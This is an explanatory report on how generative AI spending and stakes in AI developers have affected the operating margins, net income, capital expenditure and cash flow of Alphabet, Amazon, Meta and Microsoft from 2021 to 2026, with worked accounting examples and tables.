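# Did AI change the profitability of large technology firms? Net income, margins and capital spending at the largest US platform companies since 2022

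## How does AI spending enter a company's accounts?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material on request. It runs on specialised chips in large data centres, and four US technology companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on this infrastructure since late 2022. Their reported profits have changed a great deal over the same period. How much of that change comes from AI depends on what the companies would have earned without generative AI, which nobody can observe directly. It also depends on what counts as profit, because money spent on servers reduces a company's cash at once but reduces its profit only over several years.

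### The companies and the period

Alphabet, the parent of Google, earned $294.7 billion of its $402.8 billion revenue in 2025 from ads on Google Search, YouTube and partner sites, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report that a listed US company files with the securities regulator. Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other organisations, brought in $58.7 billion. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, gets nearly all its revenue from advertising and has no cloud business comparable to those of the other three.

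Amazon gets most of its revenue from retail, but its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for 63% of operating income and 23% of sales in the third quarter of 2026 (Amazon 2026). Microsoft sells software subscriptions to businesses and households and rents out computing through its Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* shows that the segment that holds Office software and LinkedIn and the segment built around Azure each supplied a little over 40% of revenue in the year to June 2026. Windows, Xbox and search advertising made up most of the rest.

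Apple serves as a comparison because it is similar in size and faced the same interest rates, inflation and tax changes, but spends far less on AI infrastructure. The comparison is loose, since Apple earns its money from phones, other devices and the services attached to them.

The period starts around 30 November 2022, when the AI developer OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the rush to build. These companies were already using AI, which Alphabet says has been foundational to its advertising for more than a decade. Profits were weak in 2022, so later growth looks larger when measured from that year than from 2021.

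Microsoft's fiscal year ends on 30 June, while Alphabet, Amazon and Meta use the calendar year. Microsoft's fiscal 2026 therefore ran from July 2025 to June 2026, and July to September 2026 is its first quarter of fiscal 2027 but the third quarter of 2026 for the other three. Quarterly figures cover the same months at all four companies, but annual figures for the same named year overlap by only six months. In its *FY27 Q1* release, Microsoft also reports revenue in two new groups, "Agents and Infra" and "Devices and Consumer", instead of the three earlier segments.

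### From revenue to operating income

An income statement starts with revenue and subtracts costs in stages. Suppose a firm has revenue of $100 billion a year and spends $40 billion on delivering its products and $30 billion on research, sales and administration. For simplicity, assume it pays no tax or interest, its customers pay immediately, and it starts the year with no older equipment on its books.

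A firm's revenue for a period includes only what it delivered in that period. Contracts for later delivery form its backlog, which accountants call remaining performance obligations. Alphabet had a backlog of $242.8 billion at the end of 2025, mostly in Google Cloud, and expected to record just over half of it as revenue within two years.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product, which for these companies includes running the data centres. Companies also use the term for the amount in dollars. The invented firm's gross margin is 60%. Subtracting the costs of research, sales and administration from the dollar amount leaves operating income, the profit before investment gains, interest and tax. The firm's operating income is $30 billion, and its operating margin, which is operating income divided by revenue, is 30%.

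Now the firm buys $12 billion of servers on the first day of the year. This is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and chips. The firm pays the whole sum at once but spreads the expense over the servers' useful life, the number of years it assumes it will use them. The expense recorded each year is called depreciation. It is $2 billion a year if the useful life is six years and $3 billion if it is four.

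If the servers bring in no extra revenue in their first year, operating income falls to $28 billion when they are depreciated over six years and $27 billion when they are depreciated over four. Operating margin falls to 28% or 27%, although the machines and their price are the same in both cases. Alphabet generally depreciates servers and network equipment in equal yearly amounts over six years, but whether such periods suit AI hardware is disputed.

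Depreciation begins only when an asset is ready for use. At Alphabet, that takes months to years after purchase, because a data centre needs land, a building and power before the servers go in. If the invented firm's servers were still in their boxes at year end, it would have spent the $12 billion, but its operating margin would still be 30%.

When a company buys servers every year, depreciation builds up gradually. A firm that spends $12 billion a year on servers with a six-year life records $2 billion of depreciation in the first year, $4 billion in the second and the full $12 billion only in the sixth. A jump in capital spending therefore reduces profits slowly, and depreciation keeps rising for years after the spending levels off.

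Where the expense appears in the accounts depends on what the servers do. Alphabet records depreciation of its technical infrastructure partly in the cost of revenue and partly in research, and Microsoft counts the cost of training AI models as research. If half of the invented firm's servers answered customers' requests and half trained new models, gross margin would fall by one percentage point to 59%, while operating margin would fall by the same two points as before. A company can therefore spend heavily on AI research without lowering its gross margin. Alphabet also keeps some of its shared AI research outside the results of its divisions, so the operating income it reports for Google Cloud does not include the full cost of the models Google Cloud sells.

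An investment can also raise operating income while lowering the margin. If the servers bring in $2 billion of new revenue with no further cost, operating income returns to $30 billion, but the margin is 29.4% because revenue is now $102 billion. The firm would need about $2.9 billion of new revenue to restore a 30% margin.

Operating income also reflects costs unrelated to AI. A $3.5 billion European Commission fine reduced Alphabet's 2025 figure, and Meta warned with its 2025 results that US trials over youth-related issues could result in a material loss.

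### Investment gains, net income and cash

Net income is the profit left after counting everything, including interest, tax and non-operating income. Non-operating income consists of gains, losses and interest from outside a company's main business. It can be large at companies with AI stakes, which are shares in AI developers, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic. Interest on debt also reduces net income, but not operating income. Alphabet's interest expense rose from $268 million in 2024 to $736 million in 2025 as its borrowing grew.

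Suppose the invented firm owns part of an AI developer, and new investors buy into the developer at a higher price. The firm has sold nothing, but it raises the recorded value of its stake by $5 billion. Its net income rises by $5 billion, while its operating income and cash don't change. Alphabet does this for most of its private holdings. It keeps each at cost until a transaction in the same or similar shares shows a new price, then books the difference as other income. For publicly traded holdings, it books the change in market price.

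Microsoft has used the equity method to account for its stake in OpenAI. This method applies when an investor has significant influence over a company without controlling it. The investor records its share of the company's profit or loss, so OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income in fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2026, Microsoft recorded a gain from OpenAI's recapitalisation, and its OpenAI investments added $6.5 billion to its pre-tax income and $5.0 billion to its net income.

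Operating cash flow is the cash that the business brings in before capital expenditure. To calculate it from net income, accountants add back expenses that used no cash, such as depreciation and pay in shares, and subtract gains that brought in no cash. They also adjust for timing, such as when customers have not yet paid their bills. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. Companies define it slightly differently. Amazon, for example, first reduces its capital expenditure by what it receives from equipment sales and incentives.

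The first year of the invented firm looks like this, in billions of dollars:

| | No servers | Servers, six-year life | Servers, four-year life | Six-year life and a $5bn paper gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Direct costs | 40 | 42 | 43 | 42 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 58% | 57% | 58% |
| Research, sales, administration | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Operating income | 30 | 28 | 27 | 28 |
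| Operating margin | 30% | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Gain on AI stake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Net income | 30 | 28 | 27 | 33 |
| Operating cash flow | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Capital expenditure | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Free cash flow | 30 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The useful life a company assigns to its servers affects its reported profit but not its cash. With the paper gain included, the firm reports a higher net income than if it had bought no servers, even though its business earned less and its free cash flow fell by 40%.

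Real accounts have more steps between profit and cash. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) traces them for the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's net income was $26.5 billion. The company added back $8.4 billion of depreciation, $8.6 billion of pay in shares and $9.0 billion of losses on securities. Changes in assets and liabilities, including unpaid customer bills and growing inventory, reduced cash by $17.4 billion. After other adjustments, operating cash flow was $42.3 billion. Capex was $51.4 billion, so free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion.

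Spending on AI hardware is not always recorded as capital expenditure. Alphabet has begun to sell complete systems built on its own AI chips, and its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. The company did not explain the increase, but chips awaiting sale could explain it. Spending on those chips lowers operating cash flow instead of adding to capital expenditure. Leasing can also keep spending out of capital expenditure. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had $58.5 billion in future payments due on leases that it had signed but that had not yet begun, mainly for data centres.

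### Routes from AI to profit

AI can change these figures by seven routes:

- New revenue comes from products that generative AI made possible, such as access to models, AI assistants on subscription and the rental of AI chips. Microsoft put its AI business at more than $37 billion a year in early 2026. That figure is a run rate, which scales up recent revenue to a full year, and it gives no indication of the profit.
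- Better existing products can earn more from the same customers. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, tied the momentum of Google Search, where revenue grew 17%, to features that write answers to users' queries. This is a chief executive's reading of the growth, and it does not isolate the effect of AI.
- Infrastructure cost covers depreciation, energy and network capacity. Alphabet expects it to rise significantly, because AI products need more computing power than its older ones.
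- Research pay has risen as the companies compete for a small number of specialists. Meta told investors in October 2025 that its costs would grow much faster in 2026, and pay for AI experts was one of the two main reasons in Local 10's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025); infrastructure was the other.
- Labour savings arise if AI lets a company do the same work with fewer employees. They lower costs throughout the income statement, usually after a one-off charge for severance.
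- Lost business is the revenue that goes to rival AI products, for instance when people put a question to a chatbot instead of a search engine. Alphabet names such competition among the factors that may affect its revenue.
- Gains on AI stakes raise net income alone. Microsoft had gains on both OpenAI and Anthropic between April and June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*.

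AI can affect a company's accounts in several ways at once. An AI-written answer in a search engine may attract more queries but cost more to produce than a page of links. A company can also own shares in an AI developer that is its customer, and Alphabet acknowledges that it must use judgment in accounting for investments in companies with which it signs commercial deals at about the same time. Gains on shares do not always come from AI alone. Alphabet's gain in the second quarter of 2026 came from holdings that included SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, as well as Anthropic, according to *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Neither Alphabet nor Microsoft has a separate line for AI in its income statement, so outsiders have to infer the net effect.

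### Several measures of profitability

"Profitability" can therefore mean gross margin, operating margin, net income or free cash flow, and these can move in opposite directions in the same quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operating income rose 30% while its net income fell 24%, mostly because it had a loss on shares after a large gain a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its free cash flow was negative. Amazon reported its highest operating margin ever for the same quarter, but also lower net income and a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion over the preceding twelve months. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI increased its net income growth, which was 32% with the stake and 18% without it.

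## What happened to profits and margins from 2021 to 2026?

The combined operating income of the four companies rose 91%, from $220 billion in 2021 to $421 billion in 2025, while their revenue grew 58%. In 2026 operating income kept rising at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft but fell at Meta, mainly because of a legal settlement. Net income rose and fell much more than operating income because three of the companies recorded large gains and losses on shares in other businesses.

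### Annual results, 2021 to 2025

The table gives the companies' reported results in billions of dollars. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its fiscal 2022 ended five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Company | Year | Revenue | Operating income | Operating margin | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2021 | 257.6 | 78.7 | 30.6% | 76.0 |
| | 2022 | 282.8 | 74.8 | 26.5% | 60.0 |
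| | 2023 | 307.4 | 84.3 | 27.4% | 73.8 |
| | 2024 | 350.0 | 112.4 | 32.1% | 100.1 |
| | 2025 | 402.8 | 129.0 | 32.0% | 132.2 |
| Amazon | 2021 | 469.8 | 24.9 | 5.3% | 33.4 |
| | 2022 | 514.0 | 12.2 | 2.4% | −2.7 |
| | 2023 | 574.8 | 36.9 | 6.4% | 30.4 |
| | 2024 | 638.0 | 68.6 | 10.8% | 59.2 |
| | 2025 | 716.9 | 80.0 | 11.2% | 77.7 |
| Meta | 2021 | 117.9 | 46.8 | 39.6% | 39.4 |
| | 2022 | 116.6 | 28.9 | 24.8% | 23.2 |
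| | 2023 | 134.9 | 46.8 | 34.7% | 39.1 |
| | 2024 | 164.5 | 69.4 | 42.2% | 62.4 |
| | 2025 | 201.0 | 83.3 | 41.4% | 60.5 |
| Microsoft (to June) | 2021 | 168.1 | 69.9 | 41.6% | 61.3 |
| | 2022 | 198.3 | 83.4 | 42.1% | 72.7 |
| | 2023 | 211.9 | 88.5 | 41.8% | 72.4 |
| | 2024 | 245.1 | 109.4 | 44.6% | 88.1 |
| | 2025 | 281.7 | 128.5 | 45.6% | 101.8 |

Measuring growth from 2022, when results were weak, exaggerates it most at Amazon and Meta. Meta's operating income nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, but its 2025 figure was only 78% higher than in 2021. Amazon's 2025 operating income was 6.5 times its 2022 level and 3.2 times its 2021 level. The starting year matters less at Alphabet, where operating income rose 72% from 2022 to 2025 and 64% from 2021 to 2025. Microsoft's operating income rose in every year in the table, although by only 6% in fiscal 2023.

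Changes in margin also depend on the starting year. Meta's operating margin in 2025 was almost 17 percentage points higher than in 2022 but less than two points higher than in 2021. Alphabet's was 5.6 points higher than in 2022 and about 1.5 points higher than in 2021. Amazon's margin rose 5.9 points from 2021, and Microsoft's rose 4.0. Of the four companies, Meta improved the most since 2022, but Amazon improved the most since 2021.

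Most of the improvement came in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, operating margin rose by one percentage point at Microsoft and 0.4 points at Amazon, and slipped slightly at Alphabet and Meta. The slowdown is consistent with AI costs starting to catch up with the revenue, but unusual charges also contributed. Alphabet's 2025 costs included the $3.5 billion European Commission fine and a $2.1 billion pay charge at Waymo, its driverless-car company, based on the estimated value of Waymo's stock (Alphabet, 2026). Without those two items, Alphabet's margin would have been 33.4%, more than a point higher than in 2024.

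Net income is a poorer guide than operating income to how the businesses performed, as it was before the AI boom. Amazon's net income exceeded its operating income in 2021 because it recorded an $11.8 billion gain on its shares in Rivian, an electric vehicle maker. In 2022 Amazon recorded a $12.7 billion loss on those shares and reported a net loss despite an operating profit. Changes in the value of stakes in AI companies have since had a much larger effect on net income.

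### Operating results in 2026

The next table shows results for the first three quarters of 2026, in billions of dollars, for the companies whose fiscal year is the calendar year. Microsoft's results for July to September appear further down, beside the effect of its OpenAI stake.

| Company | Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating income | Operating margin | Margin a year earlier | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
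| Alphabet | First | 109.9 | 39.7 | 36.1% | 33.9% | 62.6 |
| | Second | 119.8 | 40.8 | 34.0% | 32.4% | 112.2 |
| | Third | 127.6 | 40.6 | 31.8% | 30.5% | 26.5 |
| Amazon | First | 181.5 | 23.9 | 13.1% | 11.8% | 30.3 |
| | Second | 200.6 | 27.5 | 13.7% | 11.4% | 62.6 |
| | Third | 201.9 | 28.1 | 13.9% | 9.7% | 20.7 |
| Meta | First | 56.3 | 22.9 | 40.6% | 41.5% | 26.8 |
| | Second | 60.8 | 18.8 | 30.9% | 43.0% | 15.8 |
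| | Third | 64.6 | 13.0 | 20.1% | 40.1% | 9.9 |

Alphabet's margin was higher in each of the first three quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, but it fell during the year. Quarterly revenue grew by $17.7 billion between the first quarter and the third, but costs grew by $16.8 billion, so operating income rose by only about $0.9 billion.

The third-quarter comparison also overstates Alphabet's improvement, because the European fine reduced operating income in the third quarter of 2025. Alphabet (2025) calculated that the operating margin in that quarter would have been 33.9% without the fine, instead of 30.5%. Excluding the fine, the margin fell by about two points over the following year, and operating income rose by about 17%, not 30%, while revenue rose 25%.

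Alphabet's operating margin rose from 33.1% in the first half of 2025 to 35.0% in the first half of 2026, according to its second-quarter report (Alphabet, 2026). The cost of revenue fell from 40.4% of revenue to 38.0%, so gross margin improved even though very heavy spending on data centres continued and depreciation rose by 43%. The cost of revenue includes the payments Google makes to browser companies, phone makers and websites that bring it traffic. Those payments grow with advertising but not with cloud sales, so they shrink as a share of revenue when the cloud business grows faster. Research and development spending, however, rose from 14.7% of revenue to 15.3%.

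Amazon's margin rose from 11.6% to 13.4% over the same six months. Spending on technology and infrastructure, which includes most of the cost of running AWS, grew by about 0.9 percentage points as a share of sales, according to Amazon's second-quarter release (2026). The costs of goods, warehouse work, marketing and administration all fell as a share of sales, and their combined decline was three times as large as that increase. AWS supplied about two-thirds of the increase in operating income, and the North American and international businesses also earned more.

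Amazon's third-quarter margin rose 4.2 points in the table, but the underlying improvement was close to two points. The year-earlier quarter included a $2.5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission and $1.8 billion of estimated severance costs, without which the year-earlier margin would have been about 12%. Sales growth was also affected by the timing of Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, which moved from the third quarter to the second in most large countries. Amazon estimated that third-quarter sales growth of 12% would have been about four points higher without that shift.

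### Why similar stakes produce opposite results

An AI developer can lose billions of dollars a year while investors pay rising prices for its shares. Its shareholders may report a loss or a gain, depending on whether their accounting method records the developer's losses or the increase in the value of its shares.

Microsoft has used the equity method to account for its stake in OpenAI. Under this method, an investor records its share of the company's profit or loss because it has enough influence to take part in the business. Accountants usually presume that an investor has this influence if it holds about 20% or more of the voting shares. A rise in the market price of the shares does not affect the amount recorded.

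An investor with a smaller or non-voting stake has no such influence and is closer to an ordinary shareholder, who is concerned with the share price. Alphabet and Amazon revalue much of their investment in Anthropic based on the price of its shares, so Anthropic's losses do not directly enter their accounts.

Suppose an AI developer loses $10 billion in a quarter. During the same quarter, its staff sell some of their shares to outside investors at a price that raises the company's valuation from $400 billion to $600 billion. An investor that owns 25% and uses the equity method records a loss of $2.5 billion, while one that owns 10% and revalues its shares records a gain of $20 billion. Neither has received or paid any cash.

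The equity method can also produce gains. If the developer issues new shares at a high price, the investor owns a smaller percentage of a company with more assets. Accountants treat this as if the investor had sold part of its stake, and any profit on the imagined sale goes into net income.

An investor that holds debt convertible into shares may record a rise in the debt's value in "other comprehensive income", a separate statement for gains and losses not yet counted in net income. The gain moves into net income later, for example when the debt becomes shares. Part of a stake can therefore raise reported profit in a later quarter than the one in which its value rose.

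### Amazon's gains on Anthropic

Amazon has reported three large gains connected with Anthropic. The first was $9.5 billion before tax in the third quarter of 2025, when net income was $21.2 billion. The second was in the first quarter of 2026, when net income of $30.3 billion included pre-tax gains of $16.8 billion (Amazon, 2026).

In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon had operating income of $27.5 billion and other non-operating income of $53.4 billion, which it attributed primarily to Anthropic. Pre-tax income was $80.9 billion, about two-thirds of it non-operating. Net income rose 245%, to $62.6 billion. If the non-operating income was taxed at the quarter's average rate of 22.5%, net income without it would have been about $21 billion, compared with $18.2 billion a year earlier. The year-earlier quarter also included about $1 billion of similar non-operating income.

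Amazon's net income of $62.6 billion excludes a further $42.0 billion in after-tax unrealised gains on debt securities, which the company recorded in other comprehensive income. Amazon did not name the issuers of those securities in its release, but it has held a large part of its Anthropic investment as convertible notes, which belong in this category. With these gains and a few smaller items included, Amazon's comprehensive income for the quarter was $104.1 billion, almost four times its operating income.

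Moving gains from one statement to the other probably affected the first quarter as well. Amazon transferred about $4.5 billion of pre-tax gains on debt securities from comprehensive income to net income that quarter, so some of the $16.8 billion gain may reflect increases in value from earlier periods.

In the third quarter of 2026, the effect reversed, though Amazon recorded no loss on Anthropic. Operating income rose 61% to $28.1 billion, but net income fell from $21.2 billion to $20.7 billion. Amazon attributed the fall mainly to the $9.5 billion gain that had raised net income in the year-earlier quarter. Amazon's net income thus more than tripled in one quarter and fell in the next, while its operating income grew strongly in both.

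### Alphabet's gains and losses on shares

Alphabet's other income in the first half of 2026 was $135.7 billion, compared with operating income of $80.5 billion. Nearly half of its first-quarter net income came from an increase in the recorded value of its stake in Anthropic, according to the Fortune article *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter* (Roytburg, 2026).

Net income was $112.2 billion in the second quarter, nearly four times that of a year earlier. Gains on shares reached $99 billion and contributed $77.1 billion of the total after tax. Without them, net income would have been about $35 billion, roughly 24% more than the net income reported for the second quarter of 2025. Operating income grew 30%.

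Only part of these gains came from AI. Anthropic and SpaceX supplied most of them, though Roytburg describes the split between the two as unclear. Ortutay (2026), in the Associated Press report *Google's Q2 earnings of $112.11B beat Wall Street's expectations on AI boom*, attributes most of the gain to SpaceX, which went public in June. This is plausible because Google owned about 6% of SpaceX at the end of 2025, and a stake of that size would have been worth about $106 billion at the share sale's $1.77 trillion valuation. The gain would be smaller than that, because Alphabet already had the shares on its books at an earlier price. Anthropic's valuation also rose over the period, from $350 billion to $965 billion.

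For this reason, adding the whole $99 billion to AI profits would overstate them. Leaving out the Anthropic portion would also be wrong, since Alphabet did invest successfully in an AI company. It first put $300 million into Anthropic in 2023, and its total investment has since grown to $13.3 billion, with commitments of up to $30 billion more.

The more serious objection is that the two companies' results aren't independent. Alphabet's money helps Anthropic grow, Anthropic spends part of its funds on Google's computing, and a higher valuation for Anthropic raises Alphabet's net income. Robert Willens, a tax and accounting consultant whom Roytburg quotes, found it notable that such investors can "control or influence the value of one of their own assets". Other investors also have to agree to the price, so the gain isn't fictitious. But the gain and some of Google Cloud's revenue both depend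 on Anthropic's success, so they could shrink together.

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet recorded a loss of $8.66 billion on equity securities, compared with a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier, Xinhua reported. Operating income rose by $9.4 billion, but this did not offset the swing of more than $19 billion before tax, so net income fell. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 linked the loss to the same holdings in SpaceX and Anthropic that had produced the earlier gains.

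The loss reduced net income by $6.7 billion after tax, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026). Without it, net income would have been about $33 billion. If the gain in the third quarter of 2025 was taxed at a similar rate, net income for that quarter would have been about $27 billion without the gain. Excluding both the loss and the gain, net income rose about 25% instead of falling 24%. Adding the European fine back to the earlier quarter reduces the rise to about 10%. Alphabet's business earned more than it had a year before, but the improvement was much smaller than the 30% increase in operating income suggests.

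### Microsoft's losses and gains on OpenAI

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at first reduced its profits. It lowered net income by $523 million in the quarter from July to September 2024 and by $3.1 billion in the same quarter of 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also publishes an adjusted net income that excludes its investments in OpenAI. The table compares the two measures in billions of dollars.

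| July to September | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 65.6 | 77.7 | 92.3 |
| Operating income | 30.6 | 38.0 | 45.9 |
| Operating margin | 46.6% | 48.9% | 49.8% |
| Reported net income | 24.7 | 27.7 | 36.6 |
| Effect of OpenAI | −0.5 | −3.1 | +0.2 |
| Adjusted net income | 25.2 | 30.8 | 36.4 |

Microsoft's adjusted net income grew 22% in the 2025 quarter and 18% in the 2026 quarter, so the business was growing a little more slowly. Reported net income growth rose from 12% to 32% because the loss from OpenAI disappeared, which hid the slowdown. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports a $207 million gain from OpenAI in the later quarter.

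Between these two quarters, in October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft held roughly 27% of it after the restructuring and recorded a gain, which did not come from any improvement in Microsoft's own products or from a profit at OpenAI. The first quarter of fiscal 2026 had brought a loss of $3.1 billion, and the total for the year was a positive $5.0 billion, so the remaining nine months must have added about $8.1 billion to net income.

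It was also small compared with the value of the stake, which Microsoft put at about $135 billion at the time of the restructuring. At the end of September 2025, Microsoft's balance sheet showed only $11.5 billion for all its equity and similar investments. Years of OpenAI losses had reduced the recorded value of the stake while its market value rose. If Microsoft had revalued its OpenAI shares as Alphabet does, its net income would have included gains of more than $100 billion over the life of the investment.

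The adjusted figures are useful for comparing years, but they make Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI look better in periods when OpenAI loses money. Adjusted net income includes Microsoft's profit from selling computing to OpenAI but excludes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses, which come partly from paying for that computing. The adjustment covers only OpenAI, so any gains on Microsoft's stake in Anthropic remain in the adjusted figure.

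Operating income avoids most of these complications. Microsoft's operating margin rose by 2.3 percentage points between the 2024 and 2025 quarters, mainly because spending on research, marketing and administration grew only 5% while revenue grew 18%. That difference added 2.6 points to the operating margin. Gross margin fell slightly, from 69.4% to 69.0%, because the cost of running services grew faster than revenue.

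### Meta's third quarter of 2026

Meta's operating margin fell by half in July to September 2026 from a year earlier, while its net income more than tripled. Each number is misleading on its own. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26%, and costs of $51.6 billion, up 68%. Operating income fell from $20.5 billion to $13.0 billion.

The costs included $9.89 billion for an agreement that Meta reached in August with US state attorneys general, who had sued over the effect of social media on teenagers' mental health. Operating income without this charge would have been $22.88 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The fall in the margin can then be divided into two parts:

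| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, third quarter of 2025 | 20.54 ÷ 51.24 | 40.1% |
| Margin, third quarter of 2026 | 12.99 ÷ 64.60 | 20.1% |
| Total fall | 40.1 − 20.1 | 20.0 points |
| Effect of the settlement | 9.89 ÷ 64.60 | 15.3 points |
| Effect of other cost growth | 20.0 − 15.3 | 4.7 points |

About three-quarters of the fall thus has nothing to do with generative AI. The remaining 4.7 points came from other costs, which grew 36% while revenue grew 26%. If those costs had grown only as fast as revenue, they would have been about $3 billion lower.

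Much of this faster growth appears to come from AI. In January, Meta (2026) repeated its forecast that infrastructure and specialist pay would drive its 2026 costs. The second-quarter accounts in its July release (Meta, 2026) support this. Operating margin fell by 12.1 points that quarter. Legal charges of $2.4 billion account for 3.9 points of the fall and severance of $1.18 billion accounts for 1.9, which leaves about six points for everything else.

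Research and development accounted for most of the increase in costs, rising from 27% of revenue to 36%. It probably includes some of the severance, in which case the rise overstates the cost of AI work. The cost of revenue grew by less than one percentage point as a share of revenue. The operating loss of Meta's virtual-reality division barely moved, from $4.5 billion to $4.6 billion, so it does not explain the change. Meta's margin would have been 36.8% in the second quarter without the legal charges and severance, and 35.4% in the third without the settlement. Its margin in the first quarter was 40.6%, so profitability declined through the year even after these exclusions.

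Meta's net income rose 264%, from $2.7 billion to $9.9 billion, because the third quarter of 2025 had contained an even larger unusual expense. A US tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, led Meta to conclude that it could no longer expect to use certain future tax deductions, which it had been carrying on its balance sheet as an asset. It wrote down their value through a non-cash charge of $15.93 billion. Without the charge, net income in that quarter would have been about $18.6 billion, and the change to $9.9 billion would have been a fall of 47%.

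If the settlement is removed from the 2026 figure as well, net income is about $17 billion to $20 billion, depending on how much of the settlement Meta can deduct from its taxes. That is close to the adjusted figure for 2025, so Meta's underlying net income was roughly flat while its revenue grew by a quarter.

The tax charge distorts the annual figures too. Meta's net income fell 3% in 2025, to $60.5 billion, although operating income rose 20%. Meta calculated that its tax rate would have been 13% without the charge, instead of 30%. At that rate, net income would have been about $75 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, a tax benefit of $5.0 billion lifted net income to $26.8 billion, well above operating income.

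Meta recorded the settlement charge in a single quarter but will pay the cash over ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Records $9.89 Billion Teen-Safety Charge; Operating Income at $12.99 Billion* (2026). The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) put the full value of the settlement at $18 billion and reported a separate $25 billion ruling in New Mexico. That ruling is too large to be included in the quarter's costs, so more legal costs may follow.

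In July, before the settlement, Meta still expected its 2026 operating income to exceed its 2025 operating income. To match 2025, it would now need about $28.6 billion in operating income in the fourth quarter. With forecast revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion, that would require a margin of roughly 38% to 39%, higher than its underlying margin in either of the previous two quarters.

### Which operating margins rose and which fell

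Reported operating margin for July to September rose over the year at three of the four companies and fell at Meta. The last column excludes the unusual charges described above: Alphabet's European fine, Amazon's settlement and severance costs in 2025, and Meta's settlement in 2026. Excluding them changes the result for Alphabet.

| Company | Change, 2021 to 2025 (full years) | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Reported change | Change without these charges |
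|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | +1.5 points | 30.5% | 31.8% | +1.3 points | −2.1 points |
| Amazon | +5.9 points | 9.7% | 13.9% | +4.2 points | +1.9 points |
| Meta | +1.8 points | 40.1% | 20.1% | −20.0 points | −4.7 points |
| Microsoft | +4.0 points | 48.9% | 49.8% | +0.9 points | +0.9 points |

Alphabet's decline is recent. Its margin over the first nine months of 2026 was 33.9%, up from 33.4% a year earlier excluding the fine, because two good quarters outweighed a weak third quarter. Meta's decline is larger and has lasted longer. It is the only one of the four companies whose latest quarterly margin was below its 2021 average, even excluding the settlement.

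## How much was spent on infrastructure, and where did the cash come from?

The four companies spent about $416 billion on data centres, servers and other long-lived assets in 2025, and they plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Each company still brought in more cash than it spent on these assets in 2025. But capital expenditure exceeded operating cash flow at Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, and at Amazon over the preceding twelve months. Microsoft expects to avoid a shortfall, partly because it leases more of its equipment.

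### Capital expenditure since 2021

The table shows how much cash the companies paid for property and equipment, in billions of dollars, according to their annual accounts, and their latest plans for 2026. Meta's figures include repayments on finance leases, which are long leases that work much like buying on credit.

| Company | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
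| Alphabet | 24.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.4 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | 61.1 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 83.0 | 131.8 | about 220 |
| Meta | 19.2 | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft (to June) | 20.6 | 23.9 | 28.1 | 44.5 | 64.6 | about 170 |

Microsoft's planned spending is not comparable with the other figures in its row because it covers the calendar year and includes leased equipment. On that basis, Microsoft spent $118 billion in 2025, according to *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, an annual review by the industry blog Platformonomics. The $416 billion total uses the same broader measure.

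In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, capital spending fell at Amazon and Meta and barely rose at Alphabet. Microsoft, which had worked with OpenAI for years, was the first of the four to raise spending substantially. The research group Epoch AI estimates that capital spending at these companies and Oracle, a smaller cloud provider, grew by 72% a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate, spending doubles about every 15 months.

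Revenue grew much more slowly, so capital expenditure took a rising share of it. The next table uses the same payments as the first.

| Company | Share of revenue, 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | Share of operating cash flow, 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 10% | 10% | 23% | 27% | 32% | 56% |
| Amazon | 13% | 9% | 18% | 132% | 62% | 94% |
| Meta | 16% | 21% | 36% | 33% | 40% | 62% |
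| Microsoft (to June) | 12% | 13% | 23% | 27% | 32% | 47% |

Amazon's 132% in 2021 came from expanding its warehouses and delivery to handle online orders during the pandemic. Its free cash flow was negative in both 2021 and 2022, so a shortfall at Amazon is not in itself a sign of AI spending, but a shortfall is new at Alphabet and Meta. Meta also spent the largest share of its revenue, although it has no large cloud business whose customers would pay for the equipment directly.

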